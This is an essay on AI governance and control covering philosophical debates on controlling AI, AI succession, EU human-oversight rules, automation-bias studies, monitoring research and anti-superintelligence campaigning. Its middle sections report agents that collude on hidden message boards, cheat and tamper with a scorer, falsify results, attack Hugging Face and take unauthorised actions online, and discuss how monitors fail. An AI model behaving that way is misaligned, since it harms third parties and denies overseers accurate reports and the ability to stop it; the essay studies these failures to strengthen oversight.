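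The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress ban AI by default in sensitive areas of government, such as criminal investigation and domestic intelligence. The president would need a new law for each system. It notes that soldiers and civil servants have good reasons to refuse an illegal order, because they have their own duty to obey the law and lack many of the president's legal protections. The threat of prison wouldn't deter an obedient AI system. For example, software that searches everyone's records for possible crimes might catch thousands of criminals, but a corrupt president could use it only against opponents. Congress could require safeguards against this before anyone used the software.

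The article concedes much of the objection that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI, and it suggests giving Congress its own AI research office. The office wouldn't help if the president's party controlled Congress and approved everything. But even then, the president would have to describe the system and its safeguards to the opposition, which a contract with a supplier doesn't require.

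### Is it good to be in control?

In 2022, as Chin and colleagues recount, the philosopher Sven Nyholm challenged the usual assumption that controlling AI is good and losing control of it is bad. He asked what people value in control. Many philosophers think self-control is good in itself, as part of virtue or of running one's own life. Control over another person is very different, and slavery is the extreme case.

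Nyholm thinks controlling AI can resemble either of these. If a hospital uses software to pursue its own aims, the software is a kind of extension of the hospital, and controlling it is a form of self-control. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever really be persons, but he thinks complete control over a robot that looks and acts like a person would represent one person's control over another. He finds that troubling in itself. Since it may also be unsafe not to control the robot, he calls this a dilemma. He advises against building humanlike robots without a strong reason, such as therapy for autistic children.

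In a 2023 reply, the philosopher Daniela Vacek questioned both halves of the dilemma. She argued that nobody wants complete control, even over people. A jealous husband may want to choose his wife's friends, but he doesn't want to decide how often she blinks. People want considerable control over AI, and considerable control over other people is often acceptable. Teachers may exercise it over pupils, generals over soldiers and employers over staff, as long as they stay within their role. An employer may check an employee's work but shouldn't interfere with the employee's religion.

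Vacek's examples show that control over others isn't always wrong, but they are an awkward defence of permanent control over AI because the control in each is limited. An employee can resign, pupils grow up, and a soldier may refuse an unlawful order. If AI systems ever deserved the same kind of consideration as people, control over them would presumably need similar limits. Nyholm's worry about symbols is less pressing for the systems that campaigners fear most, which run in data centres and don't look human.

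A stronger argument is based on the AI's own interests. Philosophers such as Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza think AI systems could one day have minds that matter morally, and that people would then owe them what they owe other beings with such minds. Shutting down such a system or rewriting its goals might seriously wrong it. Nobody has a reliable test for such minds, so companies could create millions of them without knowing it, and would have a financial reason not to investigate thoroughly.

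This argument gives good reasons to treat AI systems carefully, but it doesn't require giving them power. Doctors may quarantine a patient who has done nothing wrong, because the patient might infect others. They still owe the patient decent treatment and must keep checking whether the quarantine is necessary. Similarly, uncertainty about whether an AI system is dangerous can justify controlling it even if it has interests, as long as people keep trying to resolve the uncertainty. The argument also gives some support to a ban, since the surest way to avoid wronging a new kind of mind is not to build it yet.

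### Handing over to AI

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, goes much further. He thinks AI, or people enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed ordinary humans. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: humanity has no single authority or agreed view of how to run the world, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. He thinks people needn't regard this as a disaster and can choose to see such beings as their offspring and take pride in what they achieve.

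The comparison with offspring should be taken seriously. Every generation loses control to the next, and most parents don't want to govern their grandchildren's lives after their own deaths. If AI successors were wiser and happier than people, holding them back just because they were made of silicon could seem selfish.

But the four reasons are about what will happen, and an inevitable outcome can still be terrible. The claim that it is inevitable is also doubtful. It rests partly on Sutton's first premise, that humanity does not agree, yet countries with deep disagreements have limited some weapons. People who want a treaty are trying to make that premise false, at least for superintelligence.

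More intelligence also doesn't guarantee a better successor. A system could be brilliant at engineering and feel nothing. If such systems replaced humanity, they might fill the galaxy with machinery, and no one would be there to enjoy it. Parents have some reason to trust their children, who share their biology and grow up among them, but much less reason to trust a machine that a company trained in a few months to score well on tests.

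Succession could also be voluntary or forced. People might gradually choose to hand over control to AI while keeping good lives, or AI might take what they have by force. Eight billion people have a claim not to be killed or dispossessed, even if the AIs that replace them are more intelligent.

Perhaps the best answer is that waiting keeps both choices open. People could still agree to succession in a century, when they know far more about which machines have minds and what those machines want. If succession is good, the delay would lose some of the benefit, but little compared with a future of millions of years. Handing over control now could be a permanent mistake. Someone who agrees with Sutton that succession would be good could therefore still want people to stay in control for now.

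### Control until when?

Keeping control for now is a different goal from keeping it forever, although campaigners seldom say which they want. The difference is not simple, because people can give an AI system a great deal of freedom without giving up control. Human control ends when people grant a power that nobody can withdraw. A city that let AI run its buses for years would still be in control if it could take the buses back.

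The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence asks for a ban that could end, but one condition for ending it is scientific consensus that superintelligence will be developed "controllably". If scientists and the public were satisfied, companies could build a superintelligence, but people would still control it. The "Stop the Race to Replace Humans" declaration has much the same structure. Neither the statement nor the declaration includes a condition under which a trustworthy superintelligence could become free of human control.

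Anthropic treats control more like a probation period. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which sets out how it wants the model to think and behave, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight during the current period of AI development. It says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows, but it treats granting AI irrevocable power as a much more serious step. It also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. If that works, Claude would be a little like a soldier who refuses to take part in a coup. But a model that can refuse its maker needs good judgement about when to do so, and one with bad judgement might resist a correction it needed.

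The constitution doesn't set a test that Claude could pass to earn more freedom. A usable test would have to specify the task, the evidence, who judges it, and how to reverse the decision. For example, a regulator might let an AI system run part of a power grid without human approval after two years of good results alongside human dispatchers, and withdraw permission if the system concealed a fault. The Institute for Law & AI describes a similar approach for government. Congress would approve a system for limited use and widen its permission as confidence grew. It could also make the permission expire unless renewed.

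Two good years can't be the only evidence, because a deceptive system could fake good behaviour for that long. Regulators would also need to examine the model's internal workings and set tests that it couldn't recognise as tests. They shouldn't treat a good record with buses as grounds for trusting the system with missiles, where it could gain much more from betrayal.

Even excellent evidence that a model was trustworthy wouldn't be enough to justify giving it power that nobody could take back, because the decision would bind people who had never agreed to it. A company that made this decision alone would be deciding humanity's future without asking. Deciding alone is also a problem for smaller steps, because Anthropic would judge whether Claude had earned more autonomy and could make a great deal of money by deciding that it had.

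## Can people exercise the control that rules give them?

People need to notice what an AI system is doing before they can decide whether to trust it more or less. Amodei's outside evaluators, the inspectors in ControlAI's draft bill, and the workers whom Narayanan and Kapoor expect to supervise machines would all have to spot trouble and act in time. Supporters of a ban think such supervision would fail with a superintelligence, however good the law was. People already supervise weaker systems, and researchers have measured how well they do it.

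### What European law demands

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, credit assessment, policing and critical infrastructure. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, setting and degree of independence.

The supplier must enable the people in charge to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, well enough to notice when it goes wrong. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, and to interpret that output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output, and to intervene or bring the system to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button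 or something similar. A grid operator that had dismissed its dispatchers couldn't meet that last requirement.

Remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, has a stricter rule. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But lawmakers may waive this rule if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can do a great deal of harm.

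None of this applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The start date for AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery is 2 August 2028. So there is no evidence yet of how regulators will enforce the article or whether it helps.

An inspector can easily check that a stop button exists, but checking that oversight is "effective" is much harder. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily do it. An official might ask reviewers whether they know about automation bias, but people can know about a bias and still have it. Manheim and Homewood complain that the Act assumes oversight works without offering evidence and leaves standards bodies to define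 it. The Act's article on oversight also sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many decisions one person may supervise.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and compared the oversight they required with research on what people can do. He concluded that people mostly can't provide that oversight. He also thought the policies did harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies blame the staff who used them. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and then get public approval, before adopting an algorithm.

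Experiments since then have mostly supported his pessimism. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the AI rating was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Experience protected radiologists only partly, as the accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent.

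Training doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group got sound advice throughout, and the other got advice with deliberate errors in half the cases. The first group scored 85 per cent and the second 73 per cent, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial was small and used written cases rather than real patients, but the doctors were free to ignore the advice and knew that such models make mistakes.

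Oversight worked better at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

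The hotline staff could check the score against the caller's account, which they had heard, and the family's records, which they could look up. The radiologists also had the image to check against, but the hotline staff had information that wasn't in the score. This was one office and one accidental fault, so it can't show how often people elsewhere would do as well. It suggests that giving reviewers their own information may help more than warning them about bias.

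Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This counts against the hope that people can supervise systems more capable than they are, though checking a task can be easier than doing it. For example, a bank clerk who is worse than the software at detecting fraud may still notice that the software has started sending money to a stranger.

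AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, are changing what reviewers do. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people use its programming agent. New users let it work without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This could be better supervision or overconfidence with an occasional correction. Telling which would require knowing how many harmful actions the users missed.

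### Seventy-two seconds

Suppose a benefits office has software that decides 2,000 claims a day, and five people who check its decisions. If each person works eight hours without a break, they have 72 seconds per decision. That is long enough to notice a wrong date of birth but not to phone the claimant. A difficult claim that takes ten minutes uses the time allotted to about eight claims. If two people had to check every claim separately, as with face recognition, each check would last 36 seconds.

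Now suppose the number of claims grows tenfold, to 20,000 a day. The five reviewers would then have 7.2 seconds for each claim. To keep the original 72 seconds, the office would need 50 reviewers, which might cost more than the software saves. It will be tempted to keep the five and accept shorter reviews, and its records would still show that a human had approved every decision.

The five reviewers could instead check a random 2,000 claims properly and leave the other 18,000 unchecked. If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, the software makes 200 mistakes a day. Reviewers who recognised every mistake they saw would catch about 20 and miss 180, but they would learn how well the software is working. If an update doubled the error rate, they would find about 40 mistakes in a day instead of 20, which is too big a jump to be likely by chance. Random sampling is good for detecting that a system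 has got worse, but it does little for the individual claimant, because a single disastrous decision would have a 90 per cent chance of going through unread.

Sorting decisions by risk protects more claimants. Liu and Xu recommend letting AI make low-risk decisions alone, having people supervise medium-risk ones, and leaving high-risk ones to people. Suppose the office can rank its claims so well that the riskiest tenth contains 70 per cent of the mistakes. The same five people would then see 140 mistakes a day instead of 20. If they recognised four-fifths of them, they would correct 112.

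Nobody would see the other 60, and the ranking might be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. If the software ranks its own decisions, for example, its confident mistakes will end up in the pile nobody reads. The reviewers could spend 200 of their 2,000 daily checks on random claims from that pile. But with about 65 mistakes among 18,200 claims, they would find only about two every three days, so they might need weeks to discover a kind of mistake that the ranking consistently misses.

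Some systems act too fast for even sampling to prevent harm. Manheim and Homewood mention the automatic control of fuel injector pumps, where engineers set strict limits in advance because no person could react in time. The benefits office could likewise bar its software from stopping a payment unless a person decides to. Such limits work when people can list the dangerous actions beforehand. An agent with an open-ended task and access to a computer network might do far more things than anyone could list, so a person or another system has to watch it.

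### The agents that nobody was watching

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack, with each agent in its own sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer system. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

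OpenAI owned the models and the computers, so it could have ended the test at any time without a law giving it that power. But the people who could have stopped the agents didn't know in time what the agents were doing. Article 14 would probably not have helped, even if it had been in force, because it concerns high-risk systems in use, not a company's internal tests.

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, which concludes that the company's current system for monitoring chains of thought (the reasoning that models write out as they work) would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had this system but wasn't running it. Henry therefore disagrees with the physicist Barak Shoshany, who called containment and monitoring "disproven" because of the incident.

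Henry is right that an alarm can't fail a test if nobody has switched it on. But OpenAI's estimate is hypothetical, and the company had an interest in believing that it had since fixed the problem. METR didn't check the estimate, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. Even with an alert, somebody would have had to read it, understand that hundreds of agents were involved, and stop them. OpenAI has also disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so there had been earlier chances to notice.

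The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read closely. They relied heavily on AI to analyse them, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although that model had been responsible for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. In one case, an AI analyst described an agent's act without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed the omission, but they couldn't have checked every account so carefully. They also couldn't question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

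Greenblatt reports that in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agents had also deliberately falsified some of the recorded results. The fakes that investigators found were simple trials and easy to spot, and they rarely seemed intended to deceive people rather than the automatic scorer. METR couldn't rule out having missed better fakes.

Anthropic has had the same problem as OpenAI. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, after a mistake in an outside evaluator's set-up connected them to the internet. In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The testers had deliberately run the models without their usual cyber safeguards, so these incidents don't show how often customers' models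 would do the same. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Even when an alarm works, someone needs the authority to respond. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis of who holds such powers at AI laboratories. The analysis identified a role that can approve a model for temporary use before an audit is complete, but no publicly named role that can withdraw that approval. Someone inside a company may well have that power, and not naming them publicly is not dangerous in itself. But an engineer who receives an alert at night needs to know whom to call, or be allowed to stop the model without asking anyone.

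### Watching models that write down less

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

A model's written reasoning is especially valuable because it can reveal a plan before the model acts. It helped METR's team work out why the July agents joined the attack. But a monitor can read only what the model writes. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*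 (2026) points out, models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time.

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues anticipated something like this in *Loss of Oversight*, AISI's report in May. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, charities and universities, and examined five sources of evidence about a model, including its behaviour, its written reasoning and its internal activity. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. This was an expert judgement rather than a measured decline, but the results for Mythos and Astra fit it. They want developers to track and report such changes, and to design models so that people can still oversee them. A company might then have to give up a more efficient way for its model to reason because nobody could read it.

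Interpretability researchers instead study the numbers that pass through a neural network as it works, which may contain information that the model never writes down. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate this internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic has commercial reasons to sound more confident, which makes the admission more believable.

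The evidence is more hopeful for narrower tasks. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire built detectors for this signal that can work in real time and at scale. However, Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Familiar kinds of cheating are also easier to recognise than new ones. Still, the detectors are relevant to the July agents, which were trying to cheat on a test.

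Even an unreliable monitor is worth having if it fails in different cases from the others. Suppose one monitor reads a model's written reasoning, another reads its internal activity, and each misses 20 per cent of dangerous actions. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). But if both miss the same actions, the combined system still misses 20 per cent. A company that reports only how well each monitor works separately therefore hasn't shown how well the monitors work together.

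Outsiders need figures like these to know whether a company's oversight is improving. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing measurements of how well people can oversee and intervene in what AI agents do on the company's systems. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators track the figures. Without that check, a company could make its oversight look better by choosing an easier measure.

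### Can oversight of weaker systems prove anything about stronger ones?

A legal right to intervene is not enough for people to control today's systems. People use that right well when they have independent information, enough time, and an alarm that indicates where to look. Companies can already provide most of this, and several of the failures of 2026 had ordinary causes, such as a monitor that wasn't running and a badly configured test. This supports Amodei's and Narayanan's view that better rules and better engineering can give people more control than they have now.

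It is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence. The July agents left clumsy fakes and wrote down their reasons, so investigators could reconstruct what they had done. A much more capable system might do neither. If its monitors then raised no alarm, it might be behaving well or it might know how to avoid them, and the transcripts might look the same in both cases.

But the July attack doesn't prove that control of stronger systems is impossible either. OpenAI wasn't using its best available monitor, and nobody knows what a well-staffed team with several independent monitors could have done. People may also be able to use trustworthy AI to supervise more capable AI, although METR's experience with its AI analyst shows that somebody would have to check the supervising AI too.

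A regulator could at least require companies to slip known mistakes into their reviewers' work and report how many the reviewers catch, rather than accept the presence of a human as proof of oversight. If the benefits office planted 100 wrong decisions in a month and its staff found 30, it would have to hire more people, improve its triage or let the software decide less. Laboratories could similarly test their monitors by having a model attempt forbidden actions in a closed environment. These tests measure performance against mistakes that people already know how to make or recognise, and nobody knows how to plant the kind that only a superintelligence would make.

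## Do campaigns move the public, legislators and elections?

A regulator could demand such tests only if legislators gave it the power. Campaigners try to persuade legislators to do so by briefing politicians, winning over the public, protesting and spending money on elections. These methods rest on different ideas about why politicians act, and a campaign can do well at any of them without getting closer to a law.

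### Briefing politicians one at a time

ControlAI assumes that most politicians ignore superintelligence because nobody has explained it to them. Its staff contact every member of a legislature, usually without an introduction, and meet whoever agrees. They describe the risk of extinction bluntly and ask each politician to sign a public statement. Later they ask signatories to speak out, call debates and propose laws. Andrea Miotti (2026) argues that countries won't make the real sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence unless their leaders understand the danger. Miotti hopes that enough countries will be persuaded to form a coalition and prevent it with inspections and sanctions, which governments have also used against the spread of nuclear weapons.

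ControlAI's campaign began in Britain in December 2024 with about three people and no parliamentary contacts. Sixteen months later it had 125 signatories. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. These figures come from a favourable assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose these ties and invite criticism, but much of their data comes from ControlAI.

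About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who hadn't already supported the cause signed after a meeting. That is a high rate, though politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email. Meetings also can't explain every signature, because even if all of the roughly 160 meetings had been with uncommitted politicians, that rate would have produced only about 78. The other politicians presumably signed by email or had already decided before their meeting.

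Emails from constituents have worked less well than meetings with politicians. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which, according to the assessment, brought in five to ten signatories, or at least 1,000 emails per signatory. About half of the meetings with uncommitted politicians produced a signature.

The 125 politicians who signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* can't all be counted as supporters of the bill that Sobel introduced in September. The statement warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security and asks the government to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but it doesn't ask for a ban. A Labour MP could sign it simply to hold the government to Labour's own manifesto. Only a little over 70 MPs and peers signed the letter backing Sobel's bill.

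The number of signatories doesn't seem to have grown much over the summer. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put it at "more than 125" at the end of July. Meanwhile, ControlAI has expanded abroad. By March it had briefed 279 lawmakers across all countries. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff had briefed 18 members of Congress, and aides in more than 90 congressional offices, in about nine months. One employee in Canada had met 100 lawmakers over a similar period, and several parliamentary hearings followed. Miotti reports that the Canadian and German operations, with one employee each, went from about 50 lawmakers to more than 100 in the first two months of 2026. These figures are for briefings, which require much less commitment from a politician than signing does.

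### Was it unusually fast?

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that its recruitment was at or near the top of the group. Five of the nine campaigns asked national politicians for something similar enough to compare as a monthly rate.

| Campaign | What politicians supported | Supporters | Months | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | A statement on superintelligence and binding rules | 125 MPs, peers and devolved legislators | 16 | 7.8 |
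| People's Pledge (2011) | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask (2005) | A parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 42 | 9.8 |
| Zero Hour (2020) | A climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 66 | 3.7 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | Open letters against net zero policies | About 50 MPs | 36 | 1.4 |

ControlAI's apparent speed in this table depends on who is counted. MPs are the hardest to recruit and matter most for passing a law, and ControlAI signed up only about 46 of them, or roughly three a month. The People's Pledge recruited MPs more than twice as fast. The assessment also gives ControlAI's share of all parliamentarians as 8.9 per cent, which seems to include the 32 devolved legislators among the signatories but not in the total. The 93 signatories in Westminster are between 6 and 7 per cent of the two Houses.

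However, recruiting 46 MPs to an idea that most of them had never considered, as ControlAI did, may well be harder than recruiting 87 to one they already held. When ControlAI started, Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. The People's Pledge also had a wealthy backer, a sympathetic press and a public that already wanted a referendum. Friends of the Earth, which ran the Big Ask, had more than 100 staff, and its supporters in parliament only had to add their names to a motion.

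However, the comparison can't show why the method works. Nobody briefed a similar group of MPs on another subject, such as AI and children. The warning about extinction might have persuaded the MPs who were briefed, or they might have responded to a well-prepared visitor with a small request, which they rarely get. All eight of the other campaigns were fairly well known and successful, yet they differ enormously in how much they achieved. The People's Pledge contributed to a referendum that changed the constitution, while Zero Hour has more than twice as many signatories and still hasn't got an act passed.

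### What happened to the kill switch

ControlAI first tried to turn signatures into law with new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would have allowed ministers to take powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Sobel tabled it in March 2026 with 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru. The full text is in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

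To order a shutdown, the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network and that this created a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and rehearse using it. The minister would have had to explain the decision to parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown.

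ControlAI promoted the amendment as possibly the first legal definition of superintelligence. The definition appears only in a duty to report every six months on what might cause an emergency. This is sensible, because no minister would have had to prove that a system was superintelligent before switching it off. The amendment is less sensible in covering only AI systems that are available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. Read literally, this excludes a model that a company is still testing, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face a month after the debate.

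The Commons discussed NC12 on 16 June, along with many other amendments. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments that MPs voted on that day, all of which lost, and NC12 is not among them. The bill then passed its third reading without NC12. Because MPs didn't vote on the amendment, ControlAI's signatories in the Commons never had to choose between the statement and their party.

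After the Hugging Face attack, members of the Lords took up the idea of a kill switch again. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, reports that they wanted a "vital safety net". Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, relays the criticism that British firms would still depend on foreign technology. The government then rejected the idea, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which repeats a BBC report. This argument works well for a superintelligence in California but less well for a system in a British data centre that is attacking the British power grid, because switching that system off would help a great deal.

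Another amendment would go further than an emergency switch. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a clause from Lord Clement-Jones, whom ControlAI names as a supporter. The clause would let the AI Security Institute set safety standards for some frontier systems, inspect those systems, and suspend any that fell short.

On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment aims to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and later regulations will set the details. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

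ControlAI can reasonably claim some part in this, because its allies had a text ready when an accident made ministers look for one. But the accident alone might have been enough, and Britain also had a new prime minister, who had given the AI minister a seat at cabinet meetings. In addition, the government's amendment is about inspection and learning from incidents, while NC12 was about shutting things down.

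Ministers largely decide which amendments succeed, and they hear mostly from the industry. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. lgonza and the co-author note that the comparison isn't like-for-like, since ControlAI mostly seeks out backbenchers, and that ministers are supposed to meet companies. Many of the industry meetings may not have been about regulation. Still, the imbalance fits what happened to NC12, which had supporters in three parties but not in the department that would have had to accept it.

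### What the public thinks, and how much it cares

Public pressure might change ministers' minds where backbenchers can't, and polls clearly show that people are uneasy about AI. *UK Compass*, a 2026 survey, found that 69 per cent of British adults were concerned about the future of AI, only 19 per cent were excited, and 65 per cent said it was developing too fast. King's College London found that the share who see more risks than benefits rose from 48 per cent in October 2023 to 52 per cent in June 2026, a small shift given how much AI changed in that time.

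Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?*, an American study from October 2025, found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on how worried people were. But the top worries of the 16 listed were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, all of which politicians could respond to without regulating superintelligence.

People can also worry about an issue without letting it affect their vote. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that works on public attitudes to AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that when voters care this little about an issue, insiders decide the policy regardless of poll results.

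Campaigners sometimes cite the same survey for a doubtful claim, that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 per cent to 36 per cent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, cite the survey as one of several polls in which concern about loss of control is "holding steady" at around 60 per cent. Seismic Foundation's own announcement, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), presents concern about AI as close to breaking into the mainstream, which would be odd if concern had fallen so sharply. A single round of interviews can't measure a two-year fall, so the claim would need an earlier poll that asked the same question. Until somebody produces one, the claim shouldn't count as evidence that warnings about extinction have backfired.

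### Should campaigners talk about extinction?

There is better evidence that those warnings don't move many people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their lives. Nuclear war also threatens everyone, and the 1983 television film *The Day After* did affect opinion about it. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the difference by pointing out that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War.

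In October 2025, a survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

This method ranks messages well but doesn't show how strong any of them is, since the least popular of four good messages would still come last. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single one could change the average a lot. One odd line about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health, and the wording of the extinction messages could have had a similar effect. Participants also didn't have to act on the messages. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, and seldom connected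 the threat to politics.

A British trial avoids some of these problems. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, jobs scored only 58 and extinction scored 14. Extinction was the least effective message in both studies, but the most effective message differed. More than a quarter of the participants went on to sign a real petition.

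ControlAI can answer that it talks about extinction constantly and gets signatures. Both can be right, because the audiences are different. Unlike someone scrolling through a phone, an MP in a private meeting has half an hour, can ask questions, and has a job that includes thinking about national emergencies. Talking about extinction also doesn't seem to displace other worries. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and America, Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about extinction raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about more immediate harms.

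The harder part of the dispute is what people will ask for once they are angry. Trippenbach and colleagues expect campaigns about jobs and children to create demand for broader rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. But a parent who is angry about chatbots may be satisfied with an age limit, which has no effect on how a laboratory trains its next model. Miotti's approach avoids this problem because politicians hear about superintelligence from the start. But even a politician who fully understands the danger may have no voters who care about it. Someone would have to connect the many people who worry about children with the few who worry about superintelligence, and none of these studies tested whether that can be done.

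### Does protest help?

Protest is supposed to make an issue impossible to ignore, but the movement against advanced AI is too small to do that through turnout. PauseAI's biggest protest until then, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. In the same period, a petition in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre.

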